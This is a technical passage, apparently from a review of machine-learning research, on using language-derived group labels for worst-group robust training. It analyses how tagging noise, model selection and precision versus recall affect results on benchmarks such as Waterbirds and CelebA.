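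This gap matters because model selection can affect worst-group accuracy more than the training method does. When models were selected without true group labels, JTT lost 24 points on Waterbirds and LBC lost about six on CelebA. A six-point loss would erase PfR's advantage over JTT on CelebA.

If B2T did use true validation labels, it is also less useful in practice, because anyone with true group labels for the 1,199 validation images of Waterbirds can run DFR on them directly, without captions, keywords or CLIP. Like B2T, DFR doesn't need group labels for the training set.

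An obvious alternative is to choose with the inferred labels, as Concept DRO does. How well this works depends on the mix of groups in the validation set. Take a tagger that is right 90% of the time and a validation set as skewed as the Waterbirds training set, where only 32% of the images tagged as waterbirds on land belong there. Suppose model A classifies 60% of the true waterbirds on land correctly and 96% of those on water, while model B manages 85% and 93%. On the inferred group they score

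$$A: \; 0.32 \times 60 + 0.68 \times 96 \approx 84, \qquad B: \; 0.32 \times 85 + 0.68 \times 93 \approx 90$$

The better model still wins, but a 25-point difference has shrunk to six. In a small validation set, random variation could easily hide it.

### Two validation images per group

True labels don't solve the problem if there are too few examples to label. Delzer and Bender tested this in an April 2026 reproducibility study. For four of their five datasets, they built versions with 800 training and 200 validation images. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. In the symmetric versions, 98% of each class had its usual attribute value, which made two minority groups. In the asymmetric versions, only one class was skewed.

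Models were chosen by their average accuracy over the four validation groups. A minority group with only two images can score only 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image moves the average by 12.5 points. In the symmetric version, one of the 98 images in a majority group moves it by about a quarter of a point. Suppose one model classifies 70% of a minority group correctly and another classifies 50%. On two images, the better model scores higher only 47% of the time, the two tie 36% of the time, and the worse model scores higher 17% of the time.

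Delzer and Bender ran DFR and Group DRO with true group labels and again with inferred ones. They inferred the labels with SpRAy, which doesn't use language. It computes heatmaps of the regions that influenced a network's decisions and clusters similar heatmaps. A person then judges which clusters reflect a spurious cue. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over the four groups of the test set.

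| Dataset | DFR, true | DFR, inferred | Group DRO, true | Group DRO, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 64.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 | 68.8 | 77.1 | 76.8 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | 57.5 | 54.0 | 56.3 | 59.6 |
| Tissue samples, asymmetric | 81.8 | 77.5 | 81.0 | 77.0 |
| Ovarian follicles | 82.7 | 76.1 | 79.2 | 73.5 |

Group DRO did about three points better with inferred labels than with true ones on two of the datasets. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to the tiny validation groups, which make the choice of model unreliable, and don't conclude that the inferred labels were better. The follicle data support this reading. That dataset kept its natural mix, with about a dozen validation images in the smallest group, and both methods did roughly six points better on it with the true labels.

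With so few examples, even correct labels may not help much. On the symmetric version of blond hair in CelebA, Group DRO with true labels raised worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 39.4%. The minority group in the test set has 165 images, so the gain is probably two more images classified correctly. DFR lowered the score to 35.8%. Both methods were at a disadvantage, since Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to an already biased network and gave DFR only 32 images, all of which the network had seen in training. But a small hospital dataset could impose similar limits, even with a perfect tagger.

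### What does the description add?

Producing a description takes effort, so methods that use one should do better than methods that don't, such as JTT. In all eight rows of the first table, the language-based method beat JTT, by 1.7 to 8.9 points. The smallest lead, LADDER's on CelebA, is uncertain because JTT's result on that dataset varied by 7.5 points.

CNC is a stronger competitor than JTT, which dates from 2021. It uses a standard network's predictions to find images of the same class that differ in the spurious attribute, then trains a new network to give them similar features. In the B2T paper, CNC reached 88.8% on CelebA and 88.5% on Waterbirds, about two points below B2T on each. In Setlur and colleagues' tests, a contrastive fine-tuning method matched PfR on CelebA and came within a point of it on Waterbirds.

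Class balancing is an alternative to inferring groups that needs only the class labels every training set already has. In *Towards Last-Layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) refitted the last layer on class-balanced data and reached 94% of DFR's performance on average, though they still used group labels to choose among models.

That percentage overstates how close the results are, because standard training alone reached 78% of DFR's worst-group accuracy in Ghosh and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds. They also tested classifier retraining (CRT), which refits the final layer with class-balanced sampling. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

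| Dataset | Standard | CRT | DFR | LADDER | CRT's share of DFR's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 79.7 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 55% |
| CelebA | 62.2 | 87.3 | 87.1 | 88.9 | 101% |

On Waterbirds, CRT reached about 90% of DFR's accuracy but only about half of DFR's gain. On CelebA, CRT matched DFR, and LADDER added just 1.6 points.

The group counts may explain this. After the classes are balanced, guessing the bird from the background alone would still be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training set. Guessing hair colour from gender in CelebA would be right only 71% of the time, because about half of the people without blond hair are women. Class balancing therefore removes much of the problem in CelebA but almost none of it in Waterbirds. A description is most useful when the attribute still predicts the class after balancing.

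Ghosh and colleagues report 86.1% on Waterbirds for a class-balanced loss applied to the whole network, close to Group DRO's 87.1% with true labels. But their table lists the same average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and spreads for LDAM, another method, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

A description can also identify attributes that clustering misses. Delzer and Bender could not get usable gender labels for CelebA from SpRAy in either version of the data. Gender shows up in many features, such as beard, make-up and the shape of the chin, so the heatmaps didn't form clear clusters. They know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy apart from manual annotation, but they didn't test a vision-language model. CLIP labels gender with at least 95% accuracy in every group once someone has named the attribute.

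## How do errors in the descriptions and labels limit the gains?

Suppose a tagger gets the background wrong in a random 5% of the Waterbirds training images. The inferred group "waterbird on land" then contains about 53 of its 56 true members, plus about 53 mislabeled images from the 1,057 waterbirds on water. At an error rate of 10%, only about a third of the images in the group belong there. Upweighting the group then mostly upweights images that the classifier already gets right.

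These errors do more damage when the minority group is rarer within its class. When the error rate equals the group's share of its class, half of the examples assigned to the group don't belong to it. The table shows the same calculation for the training sets of four benchmarks.

| Minority group | Share of its class | Precision at 1% error | Precision at 5% error | Precision at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
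| MultiNLI, entailment with negation | 2.2% | 69% | 30% | 17% |
| Waterbirds, waterbird on land | 5.0% | 84% | 50% | 32% |
| CelebA, blond men | 5.7% | 86% | 54% | 35% |
| CivilComments, toxic without identity | 41.7% | 99% | 93% | 87% |

A tagger with 95% accuracy is therefore excellent for CivilComments and poor for MultiNLI, at least if its errors are random.

### What noise does to a balanced training set

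Stromberg and colleagues worked out how such errors affect retraining. Their model has two equally common classes and two attribute values. Each of the two minority groups makes up a share $\pi_0$ of the data, and each majority group makes up $\tfrac12 - \pi_0$. Every group's features follow a symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian, with the same spread. Changing the class shifts the features by a fixed amount, and changing the attribute shifts them by another fixed amount in an unrelated direction. They train a linear classifier on unlimited data with a squared-error loss.

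The noise flips each attribute label with probability $p$, whatever the image or class. An inferred minority group gains more examples than it loses, so its apparent share grows to

$$m = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac12 - \pi_0\right)$$

Downsampling then cuts every inferred group to the same size. Training no longer uses the attribute labels after that, so only the true mix of the remaining examples matters. True minority examples can survive in two ways. Those with correct labels sit in an inferred minority group, which downsampling leaves whole. Those with flipped labels sit in an inferred majority group, which downsampling thins out. Together they make up a share of

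$$\pi = \frac{\pi_0}{4}\left(\frac{1-p}{m} + \frac{p}{\tfrac12 - m}\right)$$

With correct labels, the true minority share after downsampling is 25%, as intended. If a minority group makes up 2% of the data and 5% of the labels are flipped, its apparent share is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 48% = 4.3%. The bracket in the second formula is then 0.95/0.043 + 0.05/0.457 = 22.2, and multiplying it by 0.02/4 gives a true share of 11.1%, less than half of what it should be.

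The proof also gives the resulting worst-group accuracy. Let $d$ be the distance between the two classes and $a$ the distance between the two attribute values, both measured in standard deviations, and let $\pi$ be the true minority share in the data used for training. Then

$$\text{WGA} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d^2 - c\,a^2}{2\sqrt{d^2 + c^2 a^2}}\right), \qquad c = \frac{1 - 4\pi}{1 + 2\pi(1-2\pi)\,a^2}$$

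For Gaussian groups, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number $c$ measures how much the classifier relies on the attribute and is zero when the four groups are equally common. The last column below uses 3 for both distances as an illustration.

| Labels flipped | Apparent minority share | True share after downsampling | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 25.0% | 93.3% |
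| 1% | 2.5% | 20.1% | 92.0% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 11.1% | 87.4% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 82.2% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 3.8% | 74.0% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 2.0% | 65.2% |

At 50% noise the labels are random, so downsampling discards examples without regard to the attribute, and the minority share returns to 2%. Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy falls steadily as the noise rate $p$ rises and reaches that of standard training at $p = 0.5$. Upweighting gives the same result, because with unlimited data it has the same solution as downsampling.

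In this illustration, accuracy falls more slowly than the balance as noise increases. Noise of 5% removes more than half of the intended minority share but only about a fifth of the 28-point gain over standard training. The exact proportion depends on the two distances.

### Noise tests on five datasets

Stromberg and colleagues also flipped attribute labels at random in real datasets before refitting a network's last layer. They used half of each validation set for refitting and kept the other half, with correct labels, for choosing settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for upweighting, averaged over repeated draws of the noise. The last column shows results from balancing the classes without using attribute labels.

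| Dataset | 0% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | Class labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 74.3 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 65.1 |
| CelebA | 86.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 73.9 |
| Coloured digits | 95.2 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 91.9 |
| CivilComments | 81.1 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 80.7 | 81.5 |
| Waterbirds | 90.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 91.4 |

Class balancing is a better reference point here than standard training. The theory assumes equally common classes, but blond people are a minority in CelebA, and flipping attribute labels leaves the class labels intact. Balancing the groups would therefore balance the classes even if the attribute labels were useless, so accuracy on CelebA should fall towards the 73.9% from class balancing rather than the 44.3% from refitting without balancing.

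Measured this way, 5% noise removed 55% of the gain from attribute labels on MultiNLI, 29% on CelebA and 18% on the digits. The theory predicts larger losses where the rarest group is a smaller share of its class, and that share is about 2% in MultiNLI, 6% in CelebA and 10% in the digits. On MultiNLI, 10% noise removed almost all of the gain.

Noise barely hurt results on Waterbirds because the images for refitting came from its validation set, which is already balanced. In the formula, $\pi_0$ is then 25%, and the true share stays at 25% regardless of the noise. CivilComments is also fairly balanced between comments with and without identities. On both datasets, attribute labels did no better than class labels even when they were correct, so there was no gain for noise to reduce. The Waterbirds result is weak evidence about methods that infer groups in the training set, where only 5% of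 waterbirds are on land.

Averaging several last layers, as DFR does, does not make up for label errors. In a separate run on CelebA, averaging raised worst-group accuracy from 84.1% to 87.3% with correct labels but only from 76.9% to 77.3% with 20% noise. It reduces the effect of random sampling, but every sample comes from groups that contain the same labeling errors.

Label errors may reduce the gains more in practice than in the tests, which always used correct labels to choose settings. Someone who has only inferred labels would use those to choose settings too.

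### Does tagging error add only linearly?

PfR comes with a guarantee that looks much milder. Setlur and colleagues state that, with high probability,

$$\text{worst-group error} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\log(CK/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \text{tagging error}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $K$ the number of groups, $C$ a measure of how flexible the classifier is, and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides constant factors. The first term is the error Group DRO would make with true labels, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. Tagging error adds to this term, so a 5% tagging error should raise the total by at most about five percentage points.

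The proof does not support the stated bound for small groups. It first correctly bounds the loss on a true group by three terms: the loss on examples that belong to both the true and the inferred group, the share of the true group that the tagger missed, and the share of the inferred group that does not belong to the true group. It then replaces the last two terms, which are specific to one group, with the tagging error averaged over all examples. Setlur and colleagues give no reason why this average should be at least as large as the terms it replaces. With 5% random error on Waterbirds, the tagger misses 5% of the waterbirds on land, and 50% of the examples in the inferred group do not belong there. The two terms add up to 55 points, compared with five in the stated bound.

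A bound that does hold takes two lines to derive. Suppose the classifier's error on the inferred group is $\varepsilon$. At worst, all of these mistakes fall on true members, whose error is then $\varepsilon/\text{precision}$. The classifier may also get every missed member wrong. Hence

$$\text{error on the true group} \;\le\; \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}\,\varepsilon + (1 - \text{recall})$$

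With 5% tagging error, a classifier with a 10% error rate on the inferred group could have a 24% error rate on the true group. With 10% tagging error, the rate on the true group could be 38%. This worst case partly assumes that the classifier is right on every image wrongly included in the group. That is plausible, because those images show waterbirds on water, which a classifier that relies on the background gets right.

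PfR's actual losses compared with true labels were much smaller, between 0.3 and 2.7 points. Less accurate tags didn't consistently lead to larger losses. CelebA had the most accurate tags, with an average error below 1%, but the largest loss. CivilComments had the least accurate tags, with an average error of 7.3%, and lost 2.4 points.

Group DRO may partly explain why the drops in accuracy were small. Upweighting gives the inferred minority group a fixed share of the loss, however many examples are wrongly assigned to it. Group DRO keeps increasing the group's weight while its loss is the highest, which can offset some of the dilution from those examples. But they also lower the group's average loss, so Group DRO may shift weight to other groups too soon.

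### Precision and recall

A stricter tagger can put fewer intruders in the minority group, but it misses more true members. In Stromberg and colleagues' model, precision matters far more than recall. Balancing gives the inferred minority group a quarter of the total weight, and the true members' share of that quarter equals the precision. A tagger that found only 28 of the 56 waterbirds on land, with no intruders, would therefore leave the balance about right. The theory assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the harm of low recall, which is that a network can memorise 28 heavily weighted images more easily than 56.

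Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, measured both quantities for the waterbirds on land in the training set. Their method, PPA, uses language only for the class names. It collects CLIP's text vectors for the classes as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and removes those directions from every image vector by multiplying it by

$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z$$

What remains has lost much of the information about the bird, so a linear classifier trained on it must rely more on the background. PPA infers that the images this classifier gets wrong belong to the minority groups. It then trains a second linear layer to predict class and inferred group together, correcting for group size, and combines the groups of each class.

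| Method | Recall | Precision | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive adapters | 46.4% | 15.6% | 83.7% |
| JTT | 78.6% | 24.1% | 61.7% |
| PPA | 80.4% | 44.3% | 84.3% |

JTT and PPA found almost the same number of waterbirds on land, 44 and 45 of the 56, but JTT's set included many more images from other groups, and its worst-group accuracy was 23 points lower. The two methods also train differently, so this gap isn't strong evidence that precision matters. Contrastive adapters, which look for the minority group among CLIP's mistakes, had the lowest precision and recall but came within a point of PPA's worst-group accuracy. They use the inferred groups to make the features of images from the same class more similar, which appears to depend less on accurate groups.

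A cleaner comparison keeps PPA's training and changes only the groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 7.9 | 11.9 | 75.4 |
| Inferred, without removing class information | 81.6 | 70.0 | 89.2 |
| Inferred by PPA | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| True | 86.8 | 91.5 | 91.3 |

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was only 2.5 points lower with inferred groups, which had 44% precision and 80% recall, than with true ones. A 2% minority with 5% random label noise would have the same precision, so this result is consistent with a moderate loss. On CelebA, however, the cruder way of inferring groups lowered accuracy by over 21 points. The very low scores for standard training make every method's gain look large. Zhu and colleagues also chose the final models by worst-group validation accuracy, which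 presumably required true group labels.

They also report that PPA keeps a high worst-group accuracy when noise is below 10%. They add noise by giving each selected example a random label, which is often the one it already had. With two possible labels, 10% noise therefore changes only about 5% of the labels.

The same paper lists 61.7% on Waterbirds for B2T combined with CLIP. B2T's retrained classifier reached 90.7%, so the lower figure probably comes from using B2T's keywords in CLIP prompts without retraining, and it is not evidence that B2T's group labels are poor.

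### Is over-flagging cheap?

Kumar (2026) argues in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that precision matters less than recall. He infers groups without language, by blurring each training image and checking whether a fully trained network changes its prediction. He reasons that the network has learned a general rule for majority images but memorised the minority ones, and that memorised predictions change more easily. He then balances the inferred groups within each class and retrains. The table shows how often the test flagged each group and the accuracy after retraining.

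| Group | Flagged | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, inferred groups | Accuracy, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Across the two minority groups, the inferred labels had a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. Retraining with them still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, which is 82% of the gain from true labels. Kumar concludes that missing a minority image does more harm than giving extra weight to a majority image, which does little.

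His own figures, separated by class, suggest instead that intruders reduce the gain. Recall was nearly identical in the two minority groups, so missed images can't explain a difference between them. Among landbirds, the test flagged about 130 on water and 255 on land, a precision of 34%. Among waterbirds, it flagged 39 on land and 37 on water, a precision of 51%. Waterbirds on land, the group with the higher precision, received 82% of the gain that true labels gave them, compared with 27% for landbirds on water. However, the experiment used one dataset and one training run, and the two groups differ in other ways.

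Liu and colleagues found that JTT did worse without the waterbirds on water in its error set, even though JTT isn't meant to upweight that group. JTT doesn't balance the classes separately, so including those images also raised the weight of waterbirds as a class. This benefit disappears once a method balances the classes.

### Errors that depend on the image or the class

The theory and both noise tests use randomly flipped labels. Real taggers make more mistakes on some groups and on some kinds of image, so an overall error rate can be misleading.

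The effect of errors in CLIP's background tags on Waterbirds depends heavily on which groups contain them. Setlur and colleagues measured an average error of 3.7% and a worst-group error of 9.4%, but they don't say which group was the worst. Suppose CLIP had the same error rates on the training set. If it mistagged 9.4% of waterbirds on land and 3.7% of waterbirds on water, the inferred minority group would contain 51 true members and 39 mistagged waterbirds on water, a precision of 57%. If the two rates were swapped, the group would contain 54 true members and 100 mistagged waterbirds on water, a precision of 35%.

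A tagger that uses the bird as a clue to the background tags some waterbirds on land as "water" but rarely tags waterbirds on water as "land". The inferred minority group is therefore small but pure. The images it misses probably have the least obvious backgrounds, so retraining gives extra weight only to the clear cases. Random errors would leave a representative sample. Liu and colleagues found that swapping images in JTT's error set for random ones from the same group made little difference, but they did not test a set of only clear cases.

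Other systematic errors may be less harmful than random ones. For example, a waterbird on a narrow strip of water in front of trees may get the tag "land". It is an intruder by the dataset's labels, but it looks much like a true member of the group, so giving it extra weight should also teach the classifier to ignore trees. Some of Kumar's intruders may be of this kind, since his test selects images that are difficult for the network.

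Results on MultiNLI suggest, indirectly, that a language model's labeling errors do less harm than random ones. Stromberg and colleagues' classifier lost five points with 5% random noise, while PfR lost only 0.3 points with Llama 2's tags, which had an average error of 3.8%. One possible reason is that Llama 2 counted words such as "didn't" as negation, although the dataset's four-word definition does not. An entailment containing "didn't" is probably hard for a classifier that associates negation with contradiction, so putting it in the negation group may help. This explanation remains a guess, because the two studies also used different networks and training methods. To test it, someone could retrain the same classifier twice, once with a tagger's labels and once with true labels to which the same number of random errors had been added in each group.

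### When the description is wrong

A description error can be as damaging as the worst tagging error. If the description names an attribute that is unrelated to the spurious one, the tags contain no information about the groups that matter. In Stromberg and colleagues' model, this is equivalent to 50% noise, and the gain over standard training disappears. If the classes are unbalanced, balancing them still helps.

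When Kim and colleagues added the useless keyword "face" to "man" in B2T's CelebA experiment, worst-group accuracy barely changed, but "man" was still in the list and could still separate men from women. Finding out what happens when the only keyword is useless would require retraining with "face" alone. If the "face" tags were unrelated to gender, the result should be close to class balancing, which scored 12 points below group balancing in Stromberg and colleagues' tests.

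The result could be even worse, because the theory assumes unlimited data. If a meaningless phrase matches only a few images, balancing gives them very large weights, and the network may memorise them. Overly vague descriptions can also do harm, as Concept DRO's generic prompts did on Waterbirds.

A description can also be right but too narrow. Suppose half of the 56 waterbirds on land stand in front of bamboo and half in front of broadleaf forest, and the only keyword is "bamboo". Perfect tagging would put 28 images in the bamboo group and leave the other 28 among 1,057 waterbirds on water. After balancing, land backgrounds would receive about 51% of the waterbirds' weight, close to the intended half, but the broadleaf images would account for only 1.3 percentage points of that. The classifier could then learn to ignore bamboo and still be misled by broadleaf forest. B2T guards against this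 by merging "bamboo", "forest" and "woods" into one group.

The choice of captioner made little difference to LADDER when the attribute was easy to name. The four captioners that Ghosh and colleagues tried on CelebA gave scores within three points of one another, and even the lowest was 25 points above standard training. LADDER also consistently outperformed its competitors across the four language models they tried for turning captions into hypotheses. MAVias was similarly stable when smaller models replaced GPT-4o. However, gender and background are obvious attributes that most captioners mention, so the choice of model may still matter for subtler ones.

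A more demanding test used artificial images of coloured boxes. In one class, a yellow box was always to the left of a red one, while in the other the boxes were placed at random. The words "yellow", "red" and "box" describe both classes equally well, so a list of single keywords would miss the cue. The captions recorded the positions, and LADDER's language model correctly identified the arrangement as the attribute the classifier relied on.

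Ghosh and colleagues also kept LADDER's retraining step fixed and changed how they found the failing groups. In every experiment, LADDER's own groups gave higher worst-group accuracy than groups from Domino or Facts, another clustering method. They attribute this to Domino and Facts mixing images with different attributes in one cluster, which makes the inferred labels less accurate. The description of such a cluster fits only some of its images, so the rest get the wrong label.

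## Can training tolerate uncertain group labels?

Group DRO and reweighting treat every inferred label as certain, even if the tagger gave "land" and "water" nearly equal probability. Training can instead use the tagger's uncertainty, rely on a small number of true labels, or ignore attribute labels. On some benchmarks, each of these approaches performs almost as well as training with true labels on every example. Most of them still need some true group labels, even if only to choose settings.

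### Replacing labels with probabilities

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, replace each group label with a probability. In their method, PG-DRO, a tagger estimates the probability $p_i(a)$ that image $i$ has attribute value $a$. If the image's class is $y$, its membership $q_{ig}$ in group $g = (y, a)$ equals $p_i(a)$, and its membership in groups of other classes is zero. Training then solves

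$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g} \sum_i q_{ig}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i q_{ig}$$

The term with $C$ is Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for small groups. If every probability is 0 or 1, the objective is the same as Group DRO's.

If a landbird's background shows both a beach and the sea, the tagger might give "water" a probability of 60%. A hard label would then put the image with the 184 landbirds on water. With equal group weights, it would count 19 times as much as one of the 3,498 landbirds on land. At a probability of 49%, it would be labeled "land" and count the same as one of them. With PG-DRO, the image counts about 12 times as much at 60% (0.6 × 19 + 0.4 × 1) and 10 times as much at 49%, so a small change in the tagger's score has a small effect.

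Ghosal and Li obtained the probabilities in several ways. One version uses CLIP's similarity scores between each image and the names of the attribute values, and needs no labelled images. Another trains a network to predict the attribute, using the true labels for some or all of the validation set as training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for Group DRO with hard labels and PG-DRO with probabilities.

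| Source of the labels | Waterbirds, hard | Waterbirds, probabilities | CelebA, hard | CelebA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.6 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 88.8 |
| Predictor, 5% of validation labels | 87.5 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| Predictor, all validation labels | 88.0 | 91.0 | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| True labels | 90.7 | – | 88.7 | – |

Ghosal and Li state that, on both datasets, the CLIP version did better than the version trained on true labels. Their figures support this only on Waterbirds, and only against the predictor trained on 5% of the validation labels. That lead was 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

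The gain from probabilities was more consistent, averaging 2.1 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA across five ways of producing the labels. For two of the five, the hard-label scores match another team's published scores, so those comparisons may not be fully controlled. On Waterbirds, raising $C$ from 0 to 2 added 5.1 points, more than the probabilities did.

It is also unclear whether the CLIP version avoided using true group labels entirely. Ghosal and Li choose models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, but they don't say whether they used CLIP to infer the groups for that step.

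### When probabilities don't help

Using probabilities as group labels can dilute a rare group. If a tagger gives each of the 1,057 waterbirds on water a 5% chance of being on land, those birds add about 53 to the size of the waterbird-on-land group, nearly as much as its 56 true members.

With CLIP, the softmax temperature $T$ determines how large these probabilities are. If an image's similarity is 0.25 to "water" and 0.20 to "land", the probability of "water" is 99% when $T$ is 0.01 but only 62% when $T$ is 0.1. A few true labels would help choose $T$ by showing how often tags with a given probability are right.

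A tagger can also be confidently wrong. If CLIP tags a waterbird on land as "water" with 95% probability, the image contributes only 0.05 to its true group. CLIP correctly tagged the background for 98.3% of waterbirds on water but only 83.9% of waterbirds on land, and for 97.3% of landbirds on land but only 88.6% of landbirds on water. In both classes it did worse when the background was unusual for the bird, as one would expect if it used the bird as a clue to the background. Ghosal and Li attribute the low score for waterbirds on land to ambiguous backgrounds. Probabilities can represent that ambiguity, but they can't correct confident errors caused by the bird.

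### Planning for a known error rate

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, protect against the worst errors a tagger could plausibly have made. Their aim is a classifier that satisfies a fairness rule, such as similar true positive rates across races, when some of the race labels are wrong. If $\hat p_j$ is the distribution of examples labelled as group $j$, they solve

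$$\min_\theta f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\tilde p_j:\; \text{TV}(\tilde p_j, \hat p_j) \le \gamma_j} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p_j}[h(\theta)] \le 0 \;\text{ for every group } j$$

Here $f$ is the average loss and $h$ measures violations of the rule. The total variation distance (TV) is the share of one distribution that would have to change to produce the other. The rule must therefore hold after any replacement of up to a share $\gamma_j$ of the group's examples.

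This approach requires knowing $\gamma_j$ in advance. Wang and colleagues prove that the share of a group's true members with wrong labels is a safe value, but only if the errors leave the group's size unchanged. Inferred minority groups usually don't meet this condition. With 5% random errors on Waterbirds, mislabeled examples from other groups nearly double the size of the waterbird-on-land group, so the safe value of $\gamma_j$ could be as high as 0.5 rather than 0.05. A classifier trained to tolerate having half the group replaced is likely to be far too cautious.

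The other method needs more detailed knowledge but is less cautious. It uses a table of the probability of each true group given each inferred group, which can be estimated from a small sample with both labels. The method then assigns each example a probability for each group, and training guards against the least favourable probabilities that fit the table.

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on census and credit data with three groups each, after changing 10% to 50% of the group labels at random. On average, both satisfied the fairness rules on the true groups at every noise level, while training that ignored the label errors violated the rules more as noise increased. Both methods also raised the overall error rate, and the method based on distance generally raised it more. The tests did not measure worst-group accuracy or use images, so they are weak evidence of how well either method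 would protect a group as rare as waterbirds on land.

### Training a tagger on a few true labels

People can also label the attribute for a small sample and train a tagger on it. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, do this in five steps:

1. Take a small set with true group labels. Use half to train an attribute predictor and half to check it.
2. Train the predictor on the true labels and, for unlabelled examples, on its own confident predictions.
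3. Set a separate confidence threshold for each group, so that all groups contribute about equally to the predictor's training.
4. Tag examples that the predictor did not train on, and repeat with different splits until every training example has a tag.
5. Run Group DRO on the tags, and use the true labels to choose its settings.

Without step 3, the predictor mostly learns from its own predictions on common groups. On CelebA, with 5% of the validation labels and a single threshold for all groups, blond men made up only 0.7% of the predictor's training examples. Separate thresholds raised this to 29.5%. The share of blond men tagged correctly rose from 67.8% to 75.7%, although the labelled set contained only eight of them.

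The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of Group DRO, which had true labels for the training and validation sets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, 5% of validation labels | 87.1 | 86.7 | 76.5 | 69.5 |
| SSA, all validation labels | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO, true labels | 89.2 | 88.5 | 76.6 | 69.1 |

Five percent of the validation labels amounts to 993 images in CelebA and 4,123 sentence pairs in MultiNLI, or 0.5% and 1.4% of the two datasets. This was enough to match Group DRO on the text datasets and come within about two points of it on the image datasets. Ghosal and Li needed 7.3 hours of computing to tag Waterbirds with SSA's predictor, but only about 12 minutes with CLIP.

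They also measured both taggers' accuracy in each group of Waterbirds. The percentages fit the group sizes in the training set, so one can calculate how pure the inferred minority groups were. The last column gives worst-group accuracy for Group DRO with hard labels.

| Tagger | Waterbirds on land: recall | Precision | Landbirds on water: recall | Precision | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
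| CLIP | 84% | 72% | 89% | 63% | 87.6% |
| SSA, 5% of validation labels | 91% | 42% | 95% | 23% | 87.1% |
| SSA, all validation labels | 93% | 58% | 96% | 49% | 89.0% |

CLIP's groups had a smaller share of wrong members but missed more true ones. SSA with all the validation labels had lower precision than CLIP and higher worst-group accuracy, which somewhat supports Kumar's view that missing members do more harm than wrongly included ones. But the accuracy gap is only 1.4 points, and SSA also used true labels to choose its settings.

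On CelebA, CLIP tags gender correctly for at least 95% of each group, while SSA's predictor with 993 labels is right for only 76% of blond men. When a vision-language model already recognises the attribute, people's time is better spent checking its tags than training a new tagger.

### Which tags should people check?

The tags in the inferred minority groups are worth checking first, because these groups are small and receive the most weight. On Waterbirds, CLIP's two inferred minority groups would contain about 322 images, 7% of the training set. Checking them all would remove the roughly 112 that don't belong, but it would not find the roughly 30 true members that CLIP missed, which are scattered among the almost 4,500 other images.

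Active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples for people to label, could help find the rest. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used it to find groups of online comments, such as those that mention women or those that readers marked "disagree". A small classifier learns to detect the group from Llama 3.1's internal features. A person then labels the comments for which the classifier's predictions are least certain, and the classifier is retrained on those labels.

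For the "disagree" group, the best detector reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. Requesting labels for comments the detector was uncertain about worked better than choosing comments at random or for variety. Groups defined by identity needed only a few hundred labels, probably because the comments in them share vocabulary. A simpler detector barely improved for the "disagree" and "sad" groups with fewer than 1,000 labels. Accuracy can be misleading for a rare group because a detector that never finds a member can still score well. The study did not retrain a toxicity classifier on the groups it found.

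The same approach would have people check the images for which CLIP's scores for "land" and "water" are closest. It would miss tags that are confident but wrong, so it would help to check a random sample of the remaining tags too. That sample could also supply the error rates that Wang and colleagues' methods need.

*Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to correcting group labels inferred from language, but it corrects class labels. People correct a label only where the predictions of vision-language models differ, and training combines the corrections with those predictions. No published study appears to have corrected language-inferred group labels in this way, or with SSA or active slice discovery, and then measured worst-group accuracy.

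### Setting weights from a reference set

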